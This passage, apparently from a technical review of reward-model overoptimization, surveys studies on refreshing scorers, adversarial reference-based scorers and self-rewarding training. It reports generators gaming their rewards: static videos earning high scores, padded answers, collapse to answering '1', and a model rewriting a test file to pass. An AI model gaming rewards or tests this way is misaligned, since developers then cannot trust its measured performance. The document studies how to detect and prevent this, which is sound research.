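| Round four: equal samples from all four batches | 1,000 | Positive throughout, slightly higher |
| Round four: all four batches pooled | 4,000 | Positive throughout, highest between about 50 and 200 |

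With 1,000 pairs in each case, answers from an already trained generator prevented the collapse while answers from the starting generator did not, so freshness explains why the collapse was avoided. Pooling and equal sampling use the same four batches, so the difference in their results comes from quantity and appears mainly at moderate divergences. Wolf's team did not report training a scorer on 4,000 pairs from the starting generator, which would show how far quantity alone could delay the collapse.

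Pooling may help less when developers have more labels. Gao and colleagues found that scorers needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so a batch of 1,000 is small, and almost any extra pairs should help. But the speech results suggest that pooling also helps when labels are plentiful, since replaying old recordings improved MetricGAN+.

Pooling makes each round's scorer slower to train, so Wolf's team tried combining the scorers instead of their data. They averaged the scores from all the scorers so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the scorers' weights into a single network. With 70-million-parameter scorers, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using the newest scorer alone. With 160-million-parameter scorers, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to pooling by round four. But these two methods run every scorer on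 every answer while the generator trains, so they move the extra computation from training the scorer to training the generator.

### Where the generator restarts

Bai's team restarted from the original fine-tuned model in every round. This discards earlier training, but Wolf and colleagues found it the most reliable option. When Wolf's team instead continued from the latest generator, it overoptimized again in round two and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, despite a newly trained scorer in each.

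Loss of variety explains part of this. Wolf's team report that prolonged training had made the generator's answers much less varied, which left little to choose between in later rounds. Comparing near-identical answers can also teach the scorer only about tiny differences. The KL penalty also measured distance from the generator as it was at the start of the current round, so a generator that began a round in a bad state was penalized for leaving it.

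They also tried a compromise, which starts each round from a weighted average of two sets of weights:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous end

With η = 1 this is the same as continuing, and with η = 0 the generator restarts from its original starting point each round. Intermediate values gave steady improvement from round to round, especially with the larger scorers, but averaging did not fix the most severely overoptimized runs. OCRM's stages also continued from the current generator and did well, perhaps because each stage stopped before much damage was done.

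### A finished scorer and a new generator

Refreshing the scorer can produce a good generator without producing a scorer that works when frozen and reused. In the quadratic example with true labels, the generator is at x = 1.75 after three rounds, with a quality of 3.94. The last scorer, fitted at x = 1.5, is a line with a slope of 1. If developers freeze that line and train a new generator against it from x = 0, the new generator passes the peak and keeps going, and its quality falls to 0 at x = 4. The first generator did well because the developers replaced each line before the generator could follow it past the peak.

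Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw this in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*. As Leike and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers froze the finished scorer from their best run, which had learned from an earlier agent's play, and used it to train a new game-playing agent from scratch. The scorer's rating of the new agent rose while the agent's game score, the independent measure, fell sharply.

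In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a scorer trained alongside one agent could be used to train new ones. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, which they used to label comparisons and measure success. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot earns reward for running forwards with little effort. They trained a first agent alongside the scorer for 50 rounds, with 40 comparisons of the agent's behaviour per round, then froze the scorer and used it to train new agents from random starting weights.

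McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between batches of labels, from about 20,000 steps to 160,000, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training made the first agent better but made new agents trained with the resulting scorer worse. With long gaps between batches, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the scorer therefore had too few examples of the transition from bad running to good, which a new agent has to learn. Judging a schedule by the first agent's results can therefore favor one that produces a less useful scorer.

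In a second task, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms on a grid. The first agent rarely visited the other room, so its data hardly constrained the scores there, and some single scorers gave high scores to places nobody had labelled. Some new agents trained on single scorers did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five scorers, every new agent did at least as well as the first. Averaging left the first agent's results almost unchanged, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the benefit.

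These tasks are simple, and the results vary even among them. On a smaller grid, longer training between batches did not harm new agents. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting an existing reward function. New agents trained on the corrected versions reached near-optimal results in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. In glucose monitoring, though, results deteriorated when the new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the correction.

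Developers who only want the first agent can keep it and discard the scorer, as McKinney and colleagues acknowledge. The problem arises when they reuse the scorer with a different model or a stronger training algorithm. Restarting a language generator each round is a milder version of the same test, and it worked well for Wolf's team, probably because their generator restarted as a competent model, whereas McKinney's new agents were untrained. Pooling also keeps labelled examples from the start of the path in the scorer's training data.

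### Fresh outputs without fresh human labels

New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so several methods update the scorer with unlabelled outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first run ordinary RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They train the scorer on pairs of the starting generator's answers, labelled by people in one version of the experiment and by prompted language models in another. They then retrain the scorer using the trained generator's answers, and train a new generator from the original starting point.

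The more successful variant makes its own labels. The trained generator writes ten answers to each instruction, and a small language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If at least five answers fall into one group, the method creates a new pair. The preferred answer is the one in that group that the old scorer rates highest, and the rejected answer is chosen at random from outside the group. If no group has five answers, the method skips the instruction. The other variant creates no pairs and instead trains the scorer to represent what two answers to the same instruction have in common and to ignore the rest.

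The table gives win rates against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions:

| Method | Judged by language models | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO with the original scorer | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Retrained on shared features | 49.1% | 56.5% |
| Retrained on synthetic pairs | 50.2% | 57.4% |

The human-judged gain of 2.3 points is only slightly larger than the standard error, which is about 1.8 points for a win rate from 805 comparisons. The five-point gain on Vicuna amounts to four of its 80 instructions. Ackermann and colleagues later found that the synthetic-pair method beat PPO in only one of their four comparisons.

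The synthetic labels carry little information. Lang and colleagues compared several ways of making them with the verdicts of the language models that had labelled the original data:

| How the synthetic pairs get their labels | Agreement | Resulting win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The generator judges two of its answers | 52% | 46.0% |
| The old scorer ranks two answers | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, with no confidence threshold | 55% | 48.7% |
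| Largest group, confident cases only | 59% | 50.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. The best method gets its extra information from agreement among the generator's own answers, which can indicate correctness when a question has one answer. A request to explain why the sky is blue passed the threshold, but a question about which fruit to add to a fruit salad did not. Open-ended requests, where people's preferences matter most, therefore tend to contribute no new pairs. If most of the ten answers share an error, the method labels the error as preferred.

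Labelling the new pairs with the old scorer added no outside judgement, yet the resulting generator beat PPO by about two points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from chance or from the additional training. Length may also contribute, since the preferred synthetic answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449.

Wu and Choudhury keep the original labels and adapt the scorer's internal features instead. They applied their method, DIAL, while training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model when to refuse requests. Some prompts were harmful and others only sounded harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The scorer had been trained on labelled answers that did not come from the current generator. After each pass of PPO, the generator answered every training prompt once. They trained a second network to distinguish the scorer's features for these answers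 from its features for the labelled ones, and trained the scorer to make the two sets of features indistinguishable while still predicting the original labels.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model checked whether the generator had correctly complied or refused. Across three runs, accuracy rose faster with DIAL than with a frozen scorer, and DIAL also had higher accuracy on held-out prompts. This is encouraging, but the task suits a method that transfers an existing distinction, because refusing and complying are easy to recognize in new wording.

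DIAL gets no new verdicts, and matching the two sets of features can mislead the scorer. Half the answers in a preference dataset are rejected. If 90% of the current generator's answers are good, a perfect match would make at least 40% of its answers look rejected even though they are good. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related danger, that the scorer may align the two sets by a shortcut without carrying over the concept people cared about.

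### EvoRS: changing the criteria during training

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward by rewriting it. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scores each answer against written criteria and is not retrained on the generator's outputs. Every five training steps, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, reads recent answers with their scores, looks for a fault in the reward, and proposes several changes. The system rescores those answers under each change and adopts the one that best corrects the fault without disturbing scores that were already sound. If no change helps, the reward stays as it is.

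GPT-5.4 can change the criteria, how the model turns them into a score, or how several scores are combined. The scoring method matters because different methods miss different faults. In a test on 20 answers that cited invented authorities or showed similar signs of reward hacking, the average score was 0.96 out of 1 with a checklist, 0.71 with ordinary graded criteria, and 0.42 with a method that subtracts points for flaws. Checklists also became less able to distinguish between answers as training went on. In one run without EvoRS, the share of groups in which every answer got the same checklist score rose from 19% to 53% in 120 steps, and such groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

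The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen generator on writing and roleplay. Three other language models judged the results on public benchmarks, and the table gives their average scores. The last column shows how often an automatic audit found known reward-hacking patterns in the writing:

| Reward used in training | Writing | Roleplay | Hacking in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
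| One fixed set of criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 | – |
| EvoRS's final reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | – |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |

The gain over fixed criteria is large for roleplay but only about half a point for writing. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, the roleplay score also rose from 64.5 to 66.4, whereas using fixed criteria for each prompt lowered it to 62.0. None of these results include human judgments of the answers.

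The new information comes from GPT-5.4, which is more capable than the scoring model. The methods with fixed criteria had no such help during training, which could explain why EvoRS outperformed them. This explains less well what happened when EvoRS's final reward was used as a fixed target for another run. That reward contained all of GPT-5.4's corrections from the beginning, yet roleplay still ended slightly below its starting level. The Atari scorer also failed when it was reused this way. Criteria suited to late training may give poor guidance to a generator early in training, and a new run can expose flaws in the reward that the first run never reached.

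### Why the retrained counselling scorer still failed

Retraining improved Wolf's scorers, but in the counselling study by Baldo and colleagues, the generator exploited the retrained scorer again. The number of new pairs probably does not explain the difference, because Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000, compared with 1,000 per round in Wolf's experiment. But the generator in the counselling study was far larger and may have been better at finding the scorer's errors.

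The labels are a more probable cause. Wolf's gold scorer could give a low score to any bad answer, including one that exploited the learned scorer in a way nobody had noticed, and its scores matched the final measure of quality exactly. The counselling labels came from the penalty list and the old scorer, so they could not catch exploits that nobody had noticed.

The two results also conflict less than they appear to. Wolf's team still saw overoptimization after every refresh, but quality rose higher and fell less, which they counted as progress. There was therefore little reason to expect a single refresh in the counselling study to remove the decline. The retrained counselling scorer was frozen while a new run trained against it, much like EvoRS's final reward, and both contained corrections learned from an earlier generator's faults. Repeated rounds with psychologists' verdicts on current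 replies should reduce the decline further.

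## Training scorer and generator together against reference examples

Asking psychologists to judge every new batch of replies would be expensive, but developers who already have good examples from outside the generator can get new labels for free. They train the scorer to rank these reference examples above the generator's latest outputs, train the generator to score higher, and repeat. This method comes from generative adversarial networks, and researchers who use it often call the scorer a discriminator. MetricGAN alternates in the same way, but it labels each output with a measured quality score rather than only by where the output came from.

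### What the scorer learns to measure

For a prompt with a reference answer r and a generated answer g, the scorer minimizes

−log σ( s(r) − s(g) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reference always marked as the winner. If the reference scores 2 and the generated answer scores 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the generator then learns to write answers that score 1.8, the loss rises to 0.60, and the scorer can reduce it only by finding another difference between the generated answers and the references. Once no difference remains, the scorer can do no better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69.

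Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that with unlimited data and capacity the score becomes

s(y) = log( p(y) / π(y) ) + constant

where p(y) is the probability of answer y in the reference source and π(y) is its probability under the generator. In their example there are two kinds of answer. The reference source gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the generator does the reverse. A then scores 2.77 points more than B, so training makes A more common. When the generator also gives A 80% of the time, both kinds score the same and nothing pushes it further.

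The formula contains no term for quality, so the developers' only judgement about quality is their choice of references. If the reference source gives a brilliant answer 1% of the time and the generator gives it 2% of the time, that answer scores 0.69 points less than one that both give equally often, so training makes the brilliant answer rarer.

### CoRe: a video scorer that changes with the generator

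In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1, an open text-to-video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Their scorer is a small network attached to one of the generator's layers. It scores the noisy intermediate data that the generator would turn into a clip, never finished videos. This saves computing time but gives the score's gradient a very short path into the generator.

The training clips came from VideoDPO, a collection with a preferred and a rejected clip for each prompt. The paper calls these clips real videos but does not say who made or ranked them. VBench, a set of automatic measures, was the independent check on quality, and no people rated the results.

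The researchers first fitted the scorer to the VideoDPO pairs and froze it. They then trained the generator against it, keeping the generator's ordinary training loss as a restraint:

| Measure | Start | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Motion | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Picture quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Scorer's average for reference clips | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
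| Scorer's average for generated clips | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |

The motion measure is the share of test clips that VBench counts as moving, so the generator earned a higher reward while producing a growing share of nearly static videos. Another frozen run kept its motion, but its picture quality fell by eight points. Without the ordinary training loss, videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

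Refreshing the scorer on the generator's latest clips did not solve the problem by itself. In one such run, the average of six VBench measures was 82.01 at step 350, slightly above the original generator's 81.38, but fell to 71.88 by step 450. Motion fell from 83.72 to 16.67 over the same steps. Another run with a lower learning rate also collapsed, but later. Measures of consistency between frames rose in both runs because a still video is perfectly consistent.

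These runs trained the generator towards a fixed target score of 0.9. Su and colleagues found that the refreshed scorer gave both reference and generated clips about 0.55, so the generator could never reach the target and the loss kept updating it at every step. Their full method, CoRe, changes the training in three ways.

*A third class of clips.* A scorer that only separates references from generated clips can rely on traces of the generator that no viewer would notice. CoRe therefore also trains it to rank good reference clips above poor ones:

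−log σ( s(good) − s(generated) ) − 0.5 · log σ( s(good) − s(poor) )

The second term still teaches the scorer something about quality when the generated clips have become hard to distinguish from the references.

The generator's loss is max(0, s(good) − s(generated)), where s is the scorer's score and the good clip is a reference answer to the same prompt. The loss is zero when the generated clip scores at least as high as the reference, which happened on 44% of the generator's updates.

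A feature anchor adds a further penalty that grows with the distance between the generated clip and the good reference, measured in the scorer's input features.

CoRe also keeps the ordinary training loss and updates the scorer ten times for each update of the generator. An appendix compares the generator's objectives over 100 steps from a shared checkpoint:

| Generator's objective | Motion | Picture quality | Average of six measures |
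|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator, for comparison | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Fixed target | 56.9 | 64.1 | 79.1 |
| Relative target | 69.4 | 65.9 | 80.8 |
| Relative target and stronger feature anchor | 81.9 | 61.2 | 81.0 |
| Relative target and weaker feature anchor | 84.7 | 61.5 | 81.4 |

The relative target stopped the loss of motion, and adding the anchor then increased motion substantially. Su and colleagues explain that the anchor leads the generator to copy camera and object movement from the reference clip. They also suspect that the generator imitated the look of its low-resolution references, since picture quality fell even in clips that stayed still.

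The paper reports an average of 84.05 for the final version of CoRe. The motion score rose to 86.72, which accounts for more than the whole gain in the average, while the picture quality score fell to 64.40. The appendix is meant to list every run, but none of its entries has these scores, and the two anchored runs it lists have averages no higher than the original generator's. On the full VBench benchmark, the reported total rose from 83.96 to 84.92. The evidence that the other two approaches collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that CoRe improves on its original generator.

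### References from another image generator

Most image researchers leave PickScore frozen. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, introduced Adv-GRPO, which updates it. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 and used another generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference pictures for each prompt. If Stable Diffusion 3's pictures outscore the references on average, this counts as a sign of reward hacking, and the method retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two sets apart.

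The rule depends on the references being better than the generated pictures. If the generator actually overtook Qwen-Image, the method would respond as if the generator had exploited flaws in the scorer. An appendix reports that generated pictures outscored the references throughout training, which suggests that the rule triggered updates almost all the time.

Adv-GRPO raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, close to the 22.82 from training against a frozen PickScore. Twelve experts compared images for 100 prompts, with three verdicts per pair, and Adv-GRPO won 70% of comparisons with the frozen-PickScore model on image quality. (The paper's introduction attributes this figure to aesthetics.) Against the original Stable Diffusion 3, it won 72.6% on aesthetics but did worse on image quality, so updating PickScore reduced that loss but did not eliminate it.

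A second version replaces PickScore with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. The researchers froze DINOv2 and trained only a small classifier on its features to tell reference pictures from generated ones. This version won 72.4% of comparisons with the original generator on aesthetics and also improved quality and agreement with the prompt. It beat plain imitation of the reference pictures in over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality. However, all the outside information came from Qwen-Image, and none of the human comparisons included Qwen-Image's own pictures.

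### Learning from a teacher's answers

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student usually learns to imitate the teacher's text word by word. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a scorer that learns to rank the teacher's answers above the student's. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

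They also compared a frozen scorer with a jointly trained one. In both cases, the student first imitated the teacher for one pass through the data. The researchers trained the frozen scorer on this student's answers for two more passes, then left it unchanged. After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged about 330. The jointly trained scorer showed no such failure during its run of about 2,400 steps, including the imitation stage. Both scorers learned from the same teacher, with labels that always correctly identified where each answer came from, so the most likely cause of the difference is that only the jointly trained scorer kept receiving the student's new answers.

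GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the final answers on a scale where 50 means parity with its own answers. Imitation alone raised the 7-billion-parameter student's grade from 48.7 to 49.2, and joint training raised it to 50.8. People also compared three of the jointly trained students with their original and imitation-trained versions. The jointly trained students won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every match-up.

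### Cycling, forgetting and old outputs

A scorer that learns only from the latest outputs can make the generator cycle between opposite faults. If the generator writes too many long answers, the scorer starts to give short ones higher scores. The generator may then write too many short answers, and the scorer starts to score those lower. The scorer can also forget old faults, and the generator can then return to them. MetricGAN+ used replay to address this forgetting.

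Ma and colleagues tested whether training the scorer on old outputs helps, using the same kind of distillation from GPT-5-Chat. They kept the 4,096 most recent comparisons, which cover about 16 updates, and drew half of each scorer batch from them. Each stored comparison includes the prompt, the teacher's answer, and the student's answer. The student trained only on new answers.

Replay has a drawback here because old answers misrepresent what the student writes now. MetricGAN+ avoided this problem because a recording's PESQ score stays correct as the recording ages. In the example with answers A and B, if stored answers are evenly split and make up half the batch, the gap between the scores of A and B at the start shrinks from 2.77 to 2.01, which makes the reward less sensitive to the latest batch. But if the student has already reached the teacher's 80%, A still scores 0.77 points more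 than B, and training pushes the student past the teacher until the stored answers reflect its current output. Storing only recent answers keeps this error small.

Compared with training on current answers alone, replay raised average grades by 1.0 to 2.0 points. The result held for two students and three judges, all language models, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. In one run, they measured how often the scorer ranked the teacher's answer above a new student answer. Over 748 updates, the scorer's accuracy fell below chance six times without replay and once with it. Even without replay, accuracy averaged 89%, so the student's answers remained easy to tell apart from the teacher's.

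Smaller updates and averaging the generator's weights over time can also damp the swings, but in CoRe's experiments with a fixed target, both only slowed the collapse.

### A scorer that becomes too strong

If the scorer can distinguish every generated output from the reference examples with near certainty, all the outputs can receive almost the same low reward, so the generator learns little about what to improve. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in a model that plays chords to accompany a live melody, in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*.

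The main reward came from frozen scorers that had learned from real songs which chords belong with which melody. Training on this reward led the model to repeat a few safe chords. The researchers therefore added a second reward, −log(1 − D), where D is the probability, estimated by a scorer trained alongside the model, that a chord sequence came from a real song. This scorer receives only the chords, so it can detect monotony but not whether the chords suit the melody.

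For the first 200 steps, the researchers updated the scorer once for every five updates of the model. After that, they updated it only when the second reward averaged more than 1.0 over the last three updates. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 63%, so the scorer stayed fixed until it rated the model's chords as more likely real than not.

In simulated sessions, removing the second reward made the chords much less varied. Twelve experienced musicians played with the full system and two alternatives. They gave the full system the highest average ratings, and it was significantly better than an earlier reinforcement-learning system at adapting quickly and giving players a sense of control. One musician complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The earlier system also used less training data, so the simulations are better evidence than the ratings for the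 effect of the second reward.

The right balance depends on the scorer. CoRe needs ten scorer updates for each generator update because its small scorer barely separates the two kinds of clip. Ye and colleagues got their best results with a scorer the same size as the student. Their 3-billion-parameter student's grade fell from 48.9 to 47.8 when they replaced its 3-billion-parameter scorer with a 7-billion-parameter one. A scorer that starts too weak also hurts the student. Skipping the scorer's initial training lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's grade from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below plain imitation.

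### Shortcuts that both networks can follow

The scorer can lower its loss by detecting any difference between the references and the generated outputs, however trivial. The generator then learns to remove that difference, and the score rises without any improvement that people would notice.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, saw this when they trained a story generator against human-written stories from Reddit. A scorer that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely during training. The researchers then had a language model summarize each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the scorer only the summaries. Training became steadier and the stories improved.

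They also multiplied the scorer's reward by the result of a separate check, so an output that failed the check got no reward, however human it looked. For stories, the check was whether a language model preferred the generated story to a human one. A different, stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results. Training on the check alone gave a slightly higher win rate than training on both, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Adding the scorer kept the stories much closer to the human range of styles.

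A scorer's accuracy does not show whether it relies on a shortcut. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, compared scorers that distinguished real photographs from an image generator's pictures. One trained from scratch was 95% accurate on held-out pictures but produced the worst generator. The best results came from simple classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features, which mostly describe an image's content and structure. However, a scorer restricted to such features cannot correct flaws they do not capture.

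### When a frozen scorer is enough

Beltran-Velez and colleagues also show that joint training is not always necessary. They trained their scorer once, on real photographs and the starting generator's own pictures, and then froze it. This can work because of the KL penalty. Under a penalty with weight β, the best generator multiplies the starting generator's probabilities, π₀, by exp(s/β), where s is the score. The ideal score is log(p/π₀), where p is the reference distribution. With β = 1, the best generator is therefore π₀ · p/π₀ = p, so it matches the references without any update to the scorer.

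With β = 1 and the image generator REPA, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 6.43 to 2.14. This distance uses a different network from the scorer's, so it is a reasonably independent check. Four scorers that predict human preference, none used in training, also rated the pictures higher, but no people judged the pictures. The gains were smaller with guidance, a standard method for improving pictures during sampling.

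In theory, the generator's output is sensitive to the penalty weight β. If 80% of the reference answers are A and the rest are B, halving β would push the generator to about 98% A. In practice, the researchers got better results with a penalty five to ten times weaker than the theory prescribes, along with an added term to smooth the scorer. With a penalty 40 times weaker, the generator overfitted to the scorer and its outputs became less varied.

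The frozen scorers in the video and distillation studies had no comparable safeguard. CoRe's frozen scorer had learned only from reference clips, and the student trained with a KL penalty of just 0.001. Even a small network can exploit a fixed reward. *AdaGen* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network that only chooses sampling settings, such as the noise level at each step, for an unchanged image generator. The network earned higher scores on fixed rewards but did not reliably produce good and varied pictures, so *AdaGen* replaced those rewards with a jointly trained scorer.

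### Can the generator surpass its references?

With a perfect scorer and complete training, the generator would match the references, including their average quality, and earn no reward for exceeding it. CoRe's relative target makes this limit explicit, because a clip that scores as high as its reference earns no additional reward. Real training stops short of a complete match, so the generator could still exceed that average. In a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, a simple student concentrated on the teacher's answers that it could reproduce instead of covering them all. If those were the better answers, the student could beat the teacher's average, but the loss does not favour better answers over worse ones.

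Among these studies, only the 14-billion-parameter student appears to outperform its teacher. With GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 52.1 to the teacher's 51.7, and it also scored higher on three other test sets. But its answers were a third longer than the teacher's on the main test set and longer on the others, and the researchers had used the same judge's grades to choose which version of the student to report. No human raters compared the student with the teacher.

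Adding a second reward can improve qualities that a model does not learn from the references alone. Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs, using human repairs as references and unit tests as the second reward. The share of programs it repaired correctly rose from 50% to 65% with both rewards but did not improve with the scorer alone. The scorer kept the edits small, like those in human repairs. Their story generator's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, still well below parity at 50%.

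Faults in the references also carry over into training. In another test, a model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could earn the reward by rewriting the test file instead. The references came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them cheated in this way. An ideal scorer would discourage cheating only while the model cheated more than 10% of the time. The trained model cheated about 1% of the time, whereas models trained without the scorer cheated more than 96% of the time at every KL penalty tested. The scorer would have rewarded cheating if most of the references had cheated.

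## When the model also supplies the labels

Human verdicts and reference examples both bring outside information into training. Developers who have neither can use the generator, or a copy of it, to judge the generator's outputs. In the quadratic example, a scorer that labelled its own data never corrected its error. Real models can do better, at least for a while, because they may be better at judging answers than at writing them.

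### When judging is easier than answering

Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that can multiply reliably can therefore reject many of its own wrong factorizations. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) say a model has a positive generation-verification gap when its pick from several of its own answers is correct more often than a single answer would be.

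A model can have such a gap without any skill at checking, because its most common answer tends to be more reliable than a single attempt. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems many times each. On 70 of them, its most common answer is correct and appears in 60% of attempts. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and only 20% of attempts are correct. A single attempt is then correct 48% of the time on average. Training the model to give its most common answers could raise this to 70% with no outside information, but it would also remove the correct answers that the model sometimes found on the other 30 problems.

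The gap disappears when checking requires the same knowledge as answering. A model that misremembers a date will probably approve the wrong date too. Models can also fail at checks that look easy. *RLVP* (2026) tested whether a model could spot its own rule violations when working as an agent. The model caught the obvious ones but almost never noticed, for example, that it had overwritten a file without reading it first. Neither giving it the rules nor using a larger model helped. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports the same pattern more widely: self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere.

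### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The best-known version of the method comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. An earlier fine-tuned model wrote the judgements, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.
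2. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model being trained wrote four answers to each.
3. The same model scored each answer out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. The new model then repeated steps 2 to 4.

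GPT-4 compared the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. To test the model as a judge, the researchers measured how often it agreed with people's rankings of other answers, which were not in its training data:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human answers only | – | 65.1% |
| Judging examples added | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-training | 15.4% | 80.4% |
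| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The judging examples, which relied on human rankings, improved agreement by 13.6 points, while two rounds of self-training added only 3.0. The win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have influenced the verdicts. In a blind test with 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the final model in 66% of cases and the model trained only on human answers in 18%. The final model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggests to them that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

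After the first step, the loop also relied on a model from another company, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and determine when each round of training should stop.

### Training the judge as well

Yuan's method trains the model to write better answers but gives it no new examples of judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds such examples. The model judges each answer 11 times, then compares pairs of its own judgements to decide which is more accurate. DPO trains it on the preferred answers and judgements. To stop answers from growing longer, the method picks the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one.

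After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. GPT-4 judged the answers, and no people rated them. Yuan's method with the same length control reached 35.5%, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on training the model as a judge.

The judge soon developed a bias toward high scores. When two judgements of the same answer gave different scores, the model at first preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time, rising to 98% one round later. Training on these preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last.

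### Rewarding agreement with the majority

For mathematics, Shafayat and colleagues used a simpler reward. The generator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured accuracy on separate competition problems with known answers.

Accuracy peaked at about twice that of the original model. With two of the three training sets, it matched the accuracy from training on the true answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer "1". All 32 solutions then agreed, so each one earned the maximum reward. Training for longer on one of the easier sets also led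 to a collapse, and so did training a larger Qwen model on DAPO.

Always giving the same answer is an optimal strategy under this reward, and it may be easier to learn than solving hard problems. Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented a collapse for three passes through the data. These problems can be found without the true answers by choosing those on which the original model's solutions agree most often.

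Training was also stable, and reached similar accuracy, when the labels were the original model's majority answers and stayed fixed. Answering "1" everywhere no longer earns a high reward, because few of the fixed labels are "1". Refreshing labels usually helps because new labels correct the scorer on new outputs. Here the refreshed labels contained no outside judgments, and they let the generator change the answers it was graded against.

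### Measuring the self-confirming loop

The collapse to "1" develops gradually from ordinary mistakes. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tracks this process with three measures. The first is the average difference between the reward a solution received and the reward it deserved. The second is how closely the reward follows the model's confidence, measured by how often the model gives each answer. The third compares undeserved rewards with missed ones.

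Suppose a model writes ten solutions to each of two problems. On the first, eight are correct and agree, so majority voting rewards all ten properly. On the second, six solutions share a wrong answer, three are correct and one has a different wrong answer. The six matching solutions get a reward of 1 and the three correct ones get 0, so the next update makes the shared wrong answer more common. Across both problems, nine of the 20 rewards (45%) are wrong. If errors were equally likely for correct and incorrect solutions, there would be 11 missed rewards for every nine undeserved ones, because 11 of the 20 solutions are correct. Instead, three are missed and six are undeserved, so majority voting misjudges incorrect solutions much more often than correct ones.

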